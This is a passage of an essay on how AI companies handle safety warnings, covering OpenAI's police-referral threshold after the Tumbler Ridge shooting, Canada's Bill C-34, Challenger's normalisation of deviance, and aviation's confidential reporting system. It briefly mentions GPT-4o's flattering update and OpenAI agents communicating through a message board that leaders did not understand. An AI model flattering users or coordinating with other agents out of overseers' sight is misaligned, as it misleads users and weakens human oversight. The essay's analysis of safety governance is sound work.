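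If OpenAI relaxed its rule before February, it could have applied the new rule to accounts it had recently banned but not reported. By its own reasoning, it would then have given Van Rootselaar's name to the police before the shooting. O'Leary's letter doesn't mention such a check. A company that lowers its threshold for reporting should recheck the cases that fell just below the old one, particularly when lives may depend on them.

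OpenAI made more than 200 law enforcement referrals between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026). That is an annual rate at least 27 times the earlier figure of 15 to 30. The comparison is rough because the earlier figure came from a newspaper and OpenAI gave no baseline, but such a large increase suggests that the company changed its practice.

It is harder to establish whether the extra referrals prevent violence. OpenAI says they help disrupt plots and cites the case of a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. It told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. Police held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and orders to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies the accusation and says OpenAI handed over the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027,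 but hasn't committed to publishing how many referrals are mistaken.

The threshold for reporting something outside the company depends heavily on the type of harm. *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports from OpenAI to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026. US law requires companies to report child abuse material when they find it, and software can recognise known images. Companies have no such legal duty to report a conversation about violence, and software can't recognise one by matching it to known images.

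### Canada's proposed law

David Eby, then premier of British Columbia, wanted a national minimum standard for reporting threats because he thought companies couldn't be trusted to set their own. When Sam Altman apologised to the town, Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (DW).

The federal government's Bill C-34 relies more on disclosure. Chatbot companies would have to describe any procedure they have for reporting dangerous users to the police and publish how often they use it, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* says they would have to disclose their criteria for such reports only if they had any, so a company could apparently have none. CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026) reports that a House of Commons committee was still studying the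 bill on 19 November.

Geist (2026) favours a similar approach in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*. The lawyer Cynthia Khoo similarly warned against turning AI companies into "a private surveillance wing of law enforcement". People who fear a police visit may stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, including people it might have persuaded to get help. Automated monitoring may also flag some minority groups more often than others. Disclosure would let outsiders look for these effects, but it wouldn't have made OpenAI report Van Rootselaar.

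Companies can also do less than call the police. OpenAI can already notify parents who have linked their account to a teenager's if it detects signs of acute distress, and in April it announced a similar feature for adults who choose a trusted contact. A mistaken message to a relative usually does less harm than a mistaken police visit, so a company can send one on weaker evidence. But alerting a relative would be a poor choice when that relative might be the target, as with Van Rootselaar, whose first victims were her family.

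### Warnings that nobody owns

A company can detect a problem without making anyone responsible for it. OpenAI studied emotional reliance on ChatGPT before it released the flattering GPT-4o update, but its launch process had no step for considering the findings. In late May 2026, staff saw OpenAI's agents using a message board, yet the leaders who handled the 5 July incident didn't understand that agents were communicating. One person responsible for comparing these reports might have recognised the pattern.

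In the Tumbler Ridge case, several organisations each had part of the information, and none of them was responsible for putting it together. Police knew about the guns and the shooter's mental health, OpenAI had her ChatGPT conversations, and other websites had posts about her interest in mass shooters.

People can also get used to a warning. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets, but the shuttles had returned safely. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explains how engineers and managers gradually came to treat this damage as an acceptable risk, mostly without breaking any rules. She calls this the normalisation of deviance. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching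 because of the cold forecast, and their managers overruled them.

Decisions about police referrals could easily follow the same pattern. In the example above, about eleven in twelve users who remain after human review are harmless. A company that never reported anyone would usually see nothing bad happen, and each month without an incident would make its threshold seem more reasonable. No published evidence shows that OpenAI's staff came to think this way. The flattery in GPT-4o fits the pattern more closely, because OpenAI went back to a version that Altman had already called too sycophantic and treated it as normal.

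### What aviation does differently

In 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance, and all 92 people on board died. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain six weeks earlier after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The US set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to close that gap. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send confidential reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines and can't punish anyone. NASA's analysts may call a reporter for details before they remove the person's identity. They then warn the organisations that can fix the hazard and publish reports in a database. The Federal Aviation Administration, which does regulate airlines, generally waives penalties for unintentional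 violations if the person files a report within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

AI companies lack most of the conditions that make confidential reporting work in aviation. Their staff have no equivalent independent body to report to, and can mostly choose between their employer, a government agency that can punish the company, and a journalist. They also have less to gain, because reporting can protect a pilot's licence, while AI researchers have no licence to protect and may fear losing their jobs or valuable shares. Confidentiality would be harder to maintain too, because there are so few developers that the details of an incident could identify the person who reported it.

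Such a system is designed to find patterns and takes time, so it wouldn't replace a call to the police. But an OpenAI investigator could have used it to report that the imminence requirement was making the company pass over people who seemed dangerous. Other developers could then have checked their own rules.

### Giving warnings force

A warning is more likely to matter if someone who receives it has the power to stop the work. The experts who had doubts about GPT-4o in April 2025 could advise against the launch but couldn't block it. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can delay a release. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that internal warnings can stop a model, but news reports attribute the cancellation to internal tests and don't identify who made the decision, so they aren't evidence that the committee has used its power.

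OpenAI's newer rule for agents depends less on one person's courage, because staff pause the work unless they can quickly show that an alarm is false. A similar default for threats of violence might require investigators to report a user unless a named executive gave written reasons for refusing. This would leave a record of who made the decision, though it wouldn't guarantee a better one.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to give employees who work on critical safety risks an anonymous way to report dangers internally. Developers must also send these employees monthly updates on what the company has done and inform their directors every quarter. The law bars developers from punishing these employees for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities. But it would probably not protect an investigator worried about a single gunman, because it defines a catastrophic risk as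 one involving mass casualties or enormous damage. Because the reports are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether they have changed any decisions.

There is better evidence that outside evaluators can find faults when they work inside a company. METR and Redwood Research found faults in their trial review of OpenAI's internal systems, though they have not verified the repairs. The reviewers could warn OpenAI of a danger but had no power to halt its work. Managers would find it harder to set aside such warnings if an agreement let the reviewers tell the board directly and say publicly that they had done so.
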